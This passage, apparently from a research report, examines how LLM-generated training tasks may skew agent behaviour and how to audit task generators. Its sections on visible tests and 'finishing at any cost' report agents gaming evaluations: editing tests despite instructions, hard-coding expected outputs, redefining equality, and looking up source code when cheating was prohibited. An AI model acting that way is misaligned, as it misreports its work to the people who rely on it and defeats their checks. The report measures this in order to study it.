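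The test set would have to be much larger than Terminal-Bench. If both agents succeed about 30% of the time and make one attempt at each of n security tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly √(2 · 0.3 · 0.7 / n). With 400 tasks this is about 3 points, small enough to detect a 10-point gap. With four tasks, as in several of Terminal-Bench's categories, it is about 32 points.

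## Behaviours likely to be undertrained or overtrained

Six behaviours seem likely to be undertrained and four overtrained, judging by which tasks generators propose and which survive the filters. These predictions need to be checked one behaviour at a time, because an agent can earn a good overall score and still be poor at one kind of behaviour. Researchers have measured several of these behaviours in agents, but have not separated the effect of generated tasks from that of the rest of the agent's training.

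### Recognising that a task can't be done

Filters like the one Gandhi and colleagues use remove tasks that a strong model never solves, because many of those tasks are broken. But an agent trained on the remaining tasks rarely sees one where giving up is correct.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct answer, and 1 point for replying "I don't know" to a question that has no answer. It thinks that a question is unanswerable with probability q, and it would get an answerable one right with probability p. Answering then earns (1 − q) · p on average, and refusing earns q. Refusing is better when

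q > p / (1 + p)

At p = 0.5, the agent should refuse if it thinks the probability q that the question has no answer is greater than one in three. If every training question has an answer, q is always zero, so refusing is never the better choice, however small p is.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used this reward to train four small open models on about 40,000 maths competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training on answerable problems only, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these by, for example, deleting a key fact or making a condition vague.

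| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training | Answerable problems only | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths problems refused | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 9% | 99% |
| Grade-school maths problems solved | 90% | 85% |
| 2023 competition problems solved | 57% | 50% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model had practised refusing only maths problems. The fix worked less well on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems and needed a share of 30% before it learned to refuse reliably.

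This is the best evidence that leaving one kind of task out of training can weaken one behaviour. It doesn't show which tasks language models tend to propose, because the original problems came from human competitions. A language model wrote the missing tasks when asked.

Adding unanswerable questions to training is less dependable for agents that search for information. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions using Wikipedia. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from the original model refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent that had first imitated 5,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model refused only 1.8%. This is likely because the second agent almost never tried refusing, so all its attempts at an unanswerable question failed, and GRPO provides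 no learning signal when every attempt in a group gets the same reward.

Many recent models still carry on with impossible tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that several agents had solved with a fixed set of tools, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used, such as the payment tool in a payment task. This produced 1,036 tasks, and 94% of a checked sample were truly impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible and send a stop signal if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on in 23.5% of cases and the smallest Qwen3.5 model in 73.9%.

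GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the most willing to stop, but they also had the lowest success rates on the original, solvable tasks. Part of their lead could therefore come from a general tendency to give up. The study also didn't examine the models' training, so it can't link their persistence to generated tasks.

### Asking when instructions are unclear

A generator that writes a task together with its checker has to define exactly what counts as success, and will probably include that definition in the task description. Many generated environments, such as a lone computer terminal, also have nobody to answer questions. Asking a question uses up a turn and earns no reward, so training should favour guessing.

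In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents ask for missing details, using the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details that a developer would need. Agents worked from the full report, the shortened one alone, or the shortened one with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. Even with a user available, agents usually didn't ask questions unless the prompt required it.

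When agents had to ask questions, their success rate rose by up to 74% relative to working alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Some agents used the answers poorly. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the code for them anyway.

These models are now old, and GPT-4o's shortened reports left out more than real users, who tend to paste in code and error messages. The study shows that agents failed to ask questions when asking would have helped, but it doesn't compare agents trained on clear tasks with agents trained on unclear ones.

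Rewarding agents for asking more questions would be a poor fix. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often stops improving or declines as agents ask more questions, and that each question takes the user effort to answer. An agent has to learn which missing details matter and whether the user is likely to know them.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) separately scores how well a coding agent clarifies requirements and how well it builds the software. The agent first questions a simulated client about incomplete requirements. It then answers questions about what the client wants, and builds the software as a separate task. Because the instructions tell the agent to clarify, the benchmark tests how well it asks, not whether it would ask unprompted.

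Researchers could adapt the experiment by Shi and colleagues by replacing a tenth of an agent's generated tasks with shortened versions, adding a simulated user, and seeing whether the agent starts asking about other kinds of task.

### Working with several people

Both suspected sources of bias would give agents too little practice at cooperation. GPT-4o proposed multiplayer tasks much less often than people did, and such tasks are harder to simulate and check than tasks that involve moving an object.

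The closest measurements come from *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how agents handle conflicts with one another while using computers. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate at 28.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at about 25%. On the hardest tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 18.6%. Average scores were much higher, at 66.8% for GPT-6 Astra, so the agents probably completed much of the work before failing.

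We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the difficulty comes from the conflict and how much from the computer work. Other agents are also a poor substitute for people, who get tired, change their minds and may not say what is bothering them. The benchmark does count against one part of the prediction. Its tasks come from a pipeline designed to generate and verify them, so at least some tasks with several parties can have reliable checkers, and a shortage of such tasks in training wouldn't be inevitable.

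### Long repetitive work

Models tended to pick the shorter of two tedious lists when they had to do the work themselves, and an interestingness filter is meant to remove near-duplicate tasks. Either could leave an agent with little practice at repetitive work.

Filtering by difficulty could make the shortage worse. Suppose the household robot dries a fork and puts it in the right drawer 99% of the time. A developer who discards tasks with a pass rate above 70% would discard this one. But after a party, the robot has 200 pieces of cutlery to put away. If its mistakes are independent, it puts them all away without an error only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. The longer task is still difficult enough to learn from, but a generator that favours novel tasks is unlikely to propose one that repeats the same step 200 times.

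This remains a conjecture. Wang and colleagues measured which lists models chose, not how accurately they worked through long ones.

### Handling ordinary household objects

RoboGen proposes many household tasks, but a generator might propose plenty involving mugs and dishwashers and too few involving towels, bin bags and half-full bowls. This is because people rarely write about how hard to grip a wet plate, and simulators handle rigid objects more easily than cloth or liquids.

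GenSim's result with a real robot arm doesn't test this, because its tasks were tabletop arrangements. A proper test would train one robot on a generator's own mix of household tasks and another on the mix that people need, then compare their success with rigid and soft objects. Both robots would need the same objects and simulator, because the engineer's choice of these could otherwise explain a difference.

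### Leaving unrelated things undisturbed

A short checker tests whether the goal has been met and almost nothing else. If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, the robot can knock over a vase on the way and still earn full reward. Testing for every possible side effect would take far more code, and the generator would have to predict each one.

A checker can miss a rule broken partway through a task. In one task from *OCCUBENCH*, a benchmark of simulated professional work (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to deliver a package while keeping its vehicle's battery above 15% at all times. DeepSeek V3.2 set off with 28%, arrived with 12.5%, recharged to 100% and delivered the package. A checker that read only the final state would have passed this run, because the package was in the right place and the battery was full. The benchmark's checker read the whole record of actions and failed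 it.

However, the battery limit was a stated rule, whereas agents usually aren't told to leave the vase alone. In the experiments with impossible tests below, agents also sometimes edit files they were told to leave alone, but they do so to pass a test, which differs from carelessly disturbing something irrelevant.

### Reaching, collecting and navigating

A program can easily check whether an agent has reached a place or picked up an object. *Voyager*, *COvolve* and *SIMWORLD STUDIO* all rely heavily on tasks of this kind, although their developers chose the worlds in which the tasks are set.

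Too much of this practice could harm an agent by taking training time from other skills or by teaching a habit that carries over badly, but there is little evidence of either. The *SIMWORLD STUDIO* agent became much better at navigation, as its developers intended. Showing overtraining would require evidence that more navigation practice made an agent worse at something else, or that the same practice time would have been more useful elsewhere.

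### Short self-contained programs

Short programs run anywhere, finish quickly and produce output that can be checked, so generators can make thousands of them. *Absolute Zero* trains a model only on such programs. Real software work involves much larger programs whose parts depend on each other.

*ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild 200 whole programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 didn't fully rebuild any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Newer models may do better.

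The result fits the prediction, but models that had practised long programs in the right proportion would probably show it too, because a whole program gives an agent many more chances to fail. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use the same amount of computation to train one agent on many short programs and another on fewer long ones. If the second agent did much better on long programs and about as well on short ones, the usual mix would contain too many short programs.

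### Satisfying a visible test

Agents can often read or run the tests that decide their reward. Before repair, most of Ivison and colleagues' generated terminal tasks had tests that were too weak. Training on tasks like these could produce an agent that tries to pass the tests rather than complete the task.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by making honest success impossible. It uses 349 real software issues and 103 shorter programming problems, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 altered to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input. Passing therefore shows that the agent broke the instructions.

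GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions of the real issues and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off shorter problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions in the prompt not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded.

On conflicting versions of the shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

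Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on recent models, with 20 small Python tasks. In each task, four tests agreed with the instructions and one contradicted them. Ozer and Nti told the agent to follow the written specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
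|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts, so current models don't necessarily have this habit. The tasks and prompts differed from those in *ImpossibleBench*, where Claude Opus 4.1 often cheated, so the table doesn't show that Claude has improved since then.

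Models also cheat on tasks other than coding. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues to a reference answer in tasks that include creative writing and working out where a photo was taken. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and acted on more of those they found. Cheating rates differ by developer here too. In the photo task, GPT-5 cheated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

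None of these studies can attribute the cheating to generated tasks, because they test finished models with long and mostly private training histories. Ivison and colleagues' data would allow a better test, because they trained an agent on their terminal tasks before and after repairing the weak checkers. If the agent trained on the unrepaired tasks cheated more on impossible tests, weak generated checkers would be the likely cause.

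### Finishing at any cost

An agent overtrained to finish tasks may break a rule or hide a problem rather than report failure. The reason to expect this is the same as for unanswerable questions. If every training task can be completed and only completion earns reward, an honest report of failure earns no more than a careless wrong answer.

The two failures can still occur separately. Cheng and colleagues' agents had to notice that a tool was missing, and many apparently didn't. But in 97% of the 467 cheating attempts by Ozer and Nti's agents, two language models acting as judges agreed that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict. This suggests a problem with what those agents do after noticing.

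Agents often cheat less when they have an acceptable alternative to finishing. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an attempt by flagging the task for human help. On the conflicting versions of the real issues, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 attempts, although the prompt still included the statement that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. The experiment can't separate the effect of stating the priority from that of allowing an honest report.

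So the agents could follow the rule when the prompt made it clear, which looks more like a habit of finishing the task than a missing skill. Such a habit is less worrying if a short instruction can override it. But a developer can't write an instruction for every conflict an agent might meet, and instructions don't always work. When *ProgramBench* gave agents internet access and a prompt that prohibited cheating, judges still flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code.

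Pressure may make models cheat more, but the evidence is weak. Cheating among GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. Ozer and Nti's planned test combined the two kinds of pressure, and the combined effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

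### How scores vary across occupations

If generated tasks lean towards code, we might expect agents to do better in technical jobs than in other work. Hu and colleagues' benchmark has 382 tasks across 100 job scenarios, from emergency triage to customs processing. Hospitals and reactors don't offer public test systems, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates each workplace's software. The table averages the published scores of all 15 models tested.

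| Industry | Scenarios | Average completed | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 19 | 71% | 60–86% |
| Public service | 7 | 70% | 60–84% |
| Technology | 16 | 69% | 60–80% |
| Healthcare | 7 | 67% | 52–81% |
| Industrial | 12 | 65% | 51–85% |
| Science | 4 | 64% | 31–94% |
| Commerce | 9 | 63% | 50–81% |
| Agriculture and environment | 7 | 62% | 35–84% |
| Education and culture | 8 | 59% | 31–84% |
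| Transport and logistics | 11 | 57% | 40–77% |

Technology came third, just behind business and public service. This doesn't suggest a special advantage in technical work, but the tasks in different industries weren't matched for difficulty. Hu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that agents did better in business and public service because those tasks follow well-documented procedures, whereas transport tasks combine many constraints and education tasks require judgement about teaching. If they are right, agents do best at work that people have written down in detail, which would fit an influence from pretraining text.

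Individual models' scores varied much more across domains than the averages did. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78% of business tasks and 53% of commerce tasks, while Qwen 3.5 Plus completed 81% of commerce tasks and 56% of education tasks. Some of this variation is chance. The science scores are consistent with a set of only about 16 tasks, so GPT-5.2, at 94%, probably completed just two more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 81%.

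Language models wrote the benchmark's tasks, so it could also share the blind spots it might otherwise reveal. The pipeline discarded every task that its test agents always or never solved, so no agent had to recognise an impossible job. Eight agents averaged 29.3% when GPT-5.2 simulated the workplaces and 67.9% when Gemini 3 Flash did, partly because GPT-5.2 invented hospital rooms and rules that weren't in the task.

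Another result relevant to stopping comes from Hu and colleagues, who made the simulated software fail occasionally for nine of the models. Average completion fell from 67.5% to 62.6% when failures produced an error message, and to 53.4% when the software silently returned incomplete data. Agents often continued with a truncated list as if it were complete. An agent trained only in worlds where the software always works would get no practice at noticing incomplete data, but the experiment doesn't show that such training caused the problem.

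### Grading the ten behaviours

In the table, *measured* means experiments found the weakness or habit itself in agents. *Indirectly supported* means they found something closely related, and *conjectured* means the claim is based on reasoning about generators and filters. The grades don't cover what caused each behaviour, so the last column gives the closest link to training tasks.

| Behaviour | Grade | Main evidence | Link to training tasks |
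|---|---|---|---|
| **Undertrained** | | | |
| Recognising an impossible task and stopping | Measured | Nine models wrongly continued in 23.5–73.9% of cases (Cheng and colleagues) | Training only on answerable problems reduced refusals, but people wrote those problems (Shi and colleagues) |
| Asking about unclear instructions | Measured | Agents usually asked only when the prompt required it (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | None measured |
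| Working with several people | Indirectly supported | Best pass rate of 28.7% on conflicts between agents (*CLASHarness*) | GPT-4o proposed few multiplayer tasks, but not for training |
| Long repetitive work | Conjectured | Models prefer shorter tedious lists | None measured |
| Handling household objects | Conjectured | Text omits physical detail, and soft objects are hard to simulate | None measured |
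| Leaving unrelated things undisturbed | Indirectly supported | Agents edited forbidden test files (Zhong and colleagues; Ozer and Nti) | Short checkers often ignore side effects |
| **Overtrained** | | | |
| Reaching, collecting and navigating | Conjectured | No measured harm to other skills | Several systems rely on such tasks, by their developers' choice |
| Short self-contained programs | Indirectly supported | Three strong models fully rebuilt none of 200 whole programs (*ProgramBench*) | *Absolute Zero* trains only on short programs |
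| Satisfying a visible test | Measured | Cheating rates from 0% to 100% across seven recent models (Ozer and Nti) | An audit found most of one generated set's checkers too weak, but nobody tested the effect on cheating |
| Finishing at any cost | Measured | An option to ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% (Zhong and colleagues) | Filters remove impossible tasks, but no study tested the effect on cheating |

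## How to detect inherited preferences in a task generator

No study has yet traced any of those ten behaviours back to a generator's preferences. A developer who suspects such a link has to examine the generator itself, starting with the mix of tasks it produces. That mix can only be skewed relative to another mix, so the developer needs one to compare it with. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) similarly responds to the claim that language models all write alike by pointing out that responses can only be homogeneous relative to some reference distribution.

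### Five possible references

| Reference | Where the shares come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over a taxonomy | Equal shares for every category on a list | Few people need every category equally, and the list may leave some out |
| Tasks people propose | People's answers to the generator's own prompt | People may propose games when they need chores |
| Work people do | Employment or time-use statistics | Much of that work doesn't suit an agent |
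| Real user requests | Logs from an assistant already in use | People ask only for what they think it can do |
| A fixed target environment | Records from the place where the agent will work | It may not apply anywhere else |

The same set of tasks can look balanced against one reference and skewed against another. Tmax-13K is almost perfectly even across the nine subject areas that Ivison and colleagues used, but few people split their work at a terminal evenly among those areas.

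*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) provides a collection of user requests that a developer could use as a reference. It starts from 37,426 short English queries in WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o picked out the 26,070 that allow many good answers and sorted them into overlapping categories. Creative writing came up in 58.0% of them, explaining a concept in 23.6% and brainstorming in 15.2%. These percentages exclude the other main group, 8,817 queries with a single right answer, so a developer who used only the open-ended queries as a reference would underestimate the demand for work that is easy to check. The household robot needs a different reference, because people don't ask chatbots to do physical chores such as wiping the counter.

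A fixed target environment probably suits the robot best. The engineer could ask 50 customer families to spend two weeks writing down every chore they would gladly hand over. But a reference based on frequency gives almost no weight to rare events that matter a lot, such as a toddler wandering into the kitchen, so she may want to set a minimum share for those by hand. She should also choose her reference before she looks at any proposals, because one of the five options will probably make the generator look fine.

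### Comparing agent benchmarks with the labour market

The most thorough comparison of agent benchmarks with the work people do is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It compares 43 work-related agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks and activities in each job.

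Many benchmarks repeat similar tasks, so the team sampled from the larger ones in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 matched each task to the job families and activities it involved, and the team took the number of workers in each category from government statistics.

By far the largest share of the tasks fell under computer and mathematical jobs, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other job families that mostly involve digital work received very little attention:

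| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrated on two activities, getting information and working with computers. These make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters to it. The benchmarks barely covered interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs. A benchmark's size was a poor guide to its breadth. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, had tasks from two of the 23 job families, while GDPval had tasks from 11 with only 220 tasks.

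Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour areas where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. This explanation resembles the code hypothesis, but it concerns people. The study measures benchmarks, not generated training tasks, and it doesn't test the explanation. Researchers might also build programming benchmarks because they know programming best.

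Wang and colleagues found that many automatically synthesised benchmarks contain only simplified fragments of real work, whereas human-written tasks, such as GDPval's, often combine more kinds of knowledge and skill. A task generator could therefore match the labour market's mix of job families exactly and still produce tasks much narrower than the jobs.

Employment statistics also have a gap, because they count only paid jobs and leave out the hours that families spend on their own laundry and dishes.

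### A varied set can still be skewed

The diversity of a set of tasks depends on how much the tasks differ from one another, so a diverse set can still fail to match the request. Suppose a generator responds to requests for household tasks with 1,000 different pastimes, such as a treasure hunt, a card tower and a shadow-puppet show. Any measure of the distance between descriptions would rate this set as very diverse, yet it contains no housework. A thousand variations on wiping a kitchen counter would have hardly any diversity, but they might be exactly what a cleaning company needs.

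A developer who mistakes skew for low diversity may ask the generator for more variety and get more pastimes. To detect skew, she has to sort the tasks by kind and compare each kind's share with its share in the reference.

### The balance score

Ivison and colleagues calculate the *balance score* of a dataset as

Balance = exp(H) / N, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of categories, pᵢ is the share of tasks in category i, and H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The *effective number* of categories, exp(H), is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy.

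Suppose a dataset covers nine domains, with 60% of its tasks in software engineering and 5% in each of the other eight. Then

H = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 8 · 0.05 · ln 0.05) ≈ 0.306 + 1.198 ≈ 1.505

so exp(H) ≈ 4.5 and the balance score is 4.5 / 9 ≈ 0.50. In terms of entropy, the set is about as varied as one split evenly over four and a half domains.

The score doesn't show which categories are short of tasks. A dataset with its tasks spread evenly across eight domains and none in the ninth scores 8/9, or about 0.89. That is far better than the score of the dataset above, even though the agent would get no practice in the ninth domain.

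Distributions with different shapes can also have similar effective numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each one compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, even though 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Much of the apparent variety came from 132 responses that offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Of these, 85.1% used the river and the rest were scattered, but two comparisons of similar size could produce a similar score. An auditor should therefore report the largest category's share next to the effective number, and decide in advance how to count a response that suggests several tasks.

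The score's reference is always an even spread. It can be rewritten as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ · N)), and replacing the even share 1/N with the share rᵢ from any other reference gives

Match = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ))

This equals 1 when the two mixes are identical. Suppose the families' notes and a generator's tasks divide up like this:

| Kind of task | Families' notes | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning surfaces | 50% | 25% |
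| Laundry | 30% | 25% |
| Tidying | 15% | 25% |
| Games | 5% | 25% |

The generated set has a perfect balance score of 1, but its match with the families' notes is only about 0.73. A set that copied the families' mix exactly would have a match of 1 and a balance score of about 0.78. Judged by the match score, optimising the balance score would make the robot's training worse. The match score can be just as insensitive to a small category, so the engineer still has to check each ratio pᵢ / rᵢ. Here the generator proposes games five times as often as the families need them and cleaning half as often.

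### When a kind of task never appears

If 1,000 proposals contain no task that involves waiting for a toddler, the generator's true share of such tasks could still be above zero. Suppose the true share is p and the proposals are independent. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so the share is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, 3/n is a good approximation. A share below 0.3% means that the generator would supply fewer than three such tasks per thousand on average, which is enough to rule out a reference share of 20%, but not one of 0.1%.

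The bound of about 0.3% assumes that the 1,000 proposals are independent. If the generator sees its own earlier proposals, or if all 1,000 come from one prompt that happens to discourage toddler tasks, the sample contains much less information than its size suggests. A hundred independent proposals would give a bound of only 3%. The 0.3% bound also doubles, to about 0.6%, if the labelling model recognises only half of the toddler tasks.

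### Sampling and logging

The engineer can use these measures in an audit that starts with the checks that take the least work. The first step is to estimate the prior as described earlier, from 20 differently worded requests without example tasks. Each request has to ask for a task, so Kwon and Zou's neutral prompts would be too bare, but none should name an object. She could collect 50 plain-language responses to each request before asking for any code. Each response should come from a new conversation. If a kind of task makes up 5% of the proposals, a sample of 1,000 independent proposals is enough to estimate its share to within about 1.4 percentage points.

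Kwon and Zou, Jiang and colleagues, and Schaeffer and colleagues all sampled with a *top-p* of 0.9, so at each step the model could choose only from the most likely words that together make up about 90% of the probability. This can remove a rare kind of task altogether. If proposals about toddlers usually begin with a word outside that group, they will hardly ever appear, and the 0.3% bound will reflect the setting more than the model. The engineer should sample with the setting she uses in production, then again with top-p at 1, which allows every word but produces some garbled proposals.

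Next, she should record every task that a filter rejects, along with its kind, the filter and the reason. Otherwise she can't tell whether cooperation tasks are scarce because the generator rarely proposes them or because several filters each removed a few more, as in the earlier calculation. *Terminal-World* (2026) shows how much one filter can remove. The system builds terminal tasks from written descriptions of skills, and a language model rated 8,520 of them from 1 to 3 on how well they suit a terminal and how rich their content is. Only the 3,025 with top marks on both were kept. Short descriptions of ordinary office work could easily have failed on both, but only a record of the 5,495 rejections by kind would show whether they did.

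Ivison and colleagues published a useful log of this sort, sorted by defect:

| Defect that a judge model found | Tasks | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker too weak | 11,160 | 10,990 | 170 |
| Answer visible from the start | 1,592 | 1,018 | 574 |
| Instructions contradict the checker | 441 | 432 | 9 |
| Other problems | 283 | 0 | 283 |
| None | 1,125 | – | 0 |

More than half of the 1,036 discarded tasks gave away the answer. If this defect is common in one kind of task, such as security puzzles with a hidden password, repair would have removed more of that kind than others. The finished dataset is still almost even across the nine subject areas, so no area can have lost far more tasks than the others, but a narrower kind of task within an area could have. The engineer should also label each task again after repair, because repair may have changed what kind of task it is.

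### Asking people and other models

The engineer then gives people the same request. Lu and colleagues' living-room study is a good example to follow, though the engineer would recruit people who might use the robot.

A researcher who collects human answers would have to make sure that people wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human responses to three prompts, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They recommend safeguards such as attention checks and verifying where the text came from.

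Model-written answers in the human baseline make a generator look more human than it is. In the living-room study, household and relaxing activities made up 32% of people's tasks and 3% of GPT-4o's. If a similar model had written 60% of the supposedly human answers, the human share would have appeared as 0.4 · 32% + 0.6 · 3% ≈ 15%, and the gap would have shrunk from 29 points to about 12. A smaller true gap could become indistinguishable from noise. Interviewing 40 people in person may therefore be more useful than collecting 1,000 answers online.

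After that, the engineer should swap the generator for a model from a different developer and keep the prompt, filters and labelling the same. If the mix of tasks changes a lot, the two models have different priors, and at least one differs from the reference.

Changing the generator is practical even for a small team. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B, the model they were training, generate 3,100 tasks and do the checks and repairs. Training on these tasks gave a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 27.3%, close to the 29.6% from training on the full Tmax-13K. But a program chose the subjects in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show what either generator would have proposed by itself. A useful comparison has to let the generators choose the subjects.

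### Testing and retraining the agent

The audit also has to test the agent on tasks written by people, with results measured separately for each kind of task. Terminal-Bench has too few tasks in each category for this, and GDPval is only a little better. GDPval has about 24 tasks in each of its nine sectors, so with success rates around 30%, the standard error of the difference between two agents in one sector would be about 13 percentage points.

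The last step is to retrain the agent with a different mix, for example with cooperation tasks raised from 2% to 20%. If cooperation improves by much more than any other skill gets worse, the original mix undertrained it. This is the only step that tests the cause directly, and it is expensive. Ivison and colleagues estimate that commercial sandboxes (isolated computers for the agent to work in) would cost about $3,150 for one run of their 9-billion-weight model, and they also used eight machines with specialised processors for one to two days. Because such training is unstable, one run per mix wouldn't be convincing. Three runs of each of the two mixes would cost about $19,000 for the sandboxes alone.

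Each pattern of results suggests a different cause:

| What the audit finds about a kind of task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People propose it often, but several generators rarely do | A preference the models share, or a prompt that misleads all of them |
| One generator rarely proposes it, but others often do | That model's own prior |
| The generator proposes it, but the final set hardly contains it | The filters |
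| The final set hardly contains it, but the agent does it well | Transfer or earlier training |
| The agent does it badly, and more practice fixes this | Undertraining |
| The agent does it badly, and more practice doesn't help | Weak checkers, tasks of the wrong difficulty, or a limit of the model |

### The same blind spots in the audit

Most of these steps require sorting thousands of tasks into kinds, and researchers usually use a language model to do it. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with people's on 90 benchmark tasks and found about 90% agreement. Many of the disagreements involved vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. Even a fairly accurate model can badly miscount rare kinds of task. If 10 of 1,000 tasks involve cooperation and the model wrongly adds 1% of the others, it will count about 20.

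A deeper problem is that a balanced set of tasks can still be missing whole categories. According to Fan and colleagues, Endless Terminals, TermiGen and the work of Pi and colleagues all used taxonomies written by language models. Ivison and colleagues took their nine subject areas from Pi and colleagues, and had Gemini 3 Pro both write the tasks and sort them. So if Fan and colleagues are right, Tmax-13K is almost perfectly balanced across a list that originally came from a language model. The list includes security, debugging and three areas concerned with data, but nothing about dealing with people. A task that asks a terminal agent to draft an apology to a customer would fit none of the nine areas, so leaving out such tasks wouldn't lower the balance score.

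O*NET avoids this problem because its categories come from human occupations. It also helps to include a category for tasks that fit nowhere, and to have a person read them. GPT-5 classified 8.0% of the benchmark tasks as fitting no job family, and an auditor would most likely find a missing category among those tasks.

A second model is an imperfect check on a task generator, because different models can give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times each, then measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models to the same query averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce diversity if their training gave them the same tendencies. In an audit, a generator,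 a replacement generator and a labelling model could therefore agree perfectly while all overlooking the same kind of task.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the evidence for this effect, which Jiang and colleagues call the Artificial Hivemind, is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same query share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ, so a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it seems next to the 0.11 or so between answers to unrelated queries. For same-query answers with different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% above 0.8 in one of their tests. That is two to three times the rate that different ideas would produce, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests. Jiang and colleagues themselves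 describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Neither team measured how similar people's answers are. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may be copying human habits faithfully. The strongest reason to include people in the audit is that only a human comparison can show whether two models that agree share a bias or have both learned what people want. The evidence also comes from answers to chatbot queries, and researchers haven't yet tested whether models converge as strongly when they propose training tasks.

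### Letting a program find the categories

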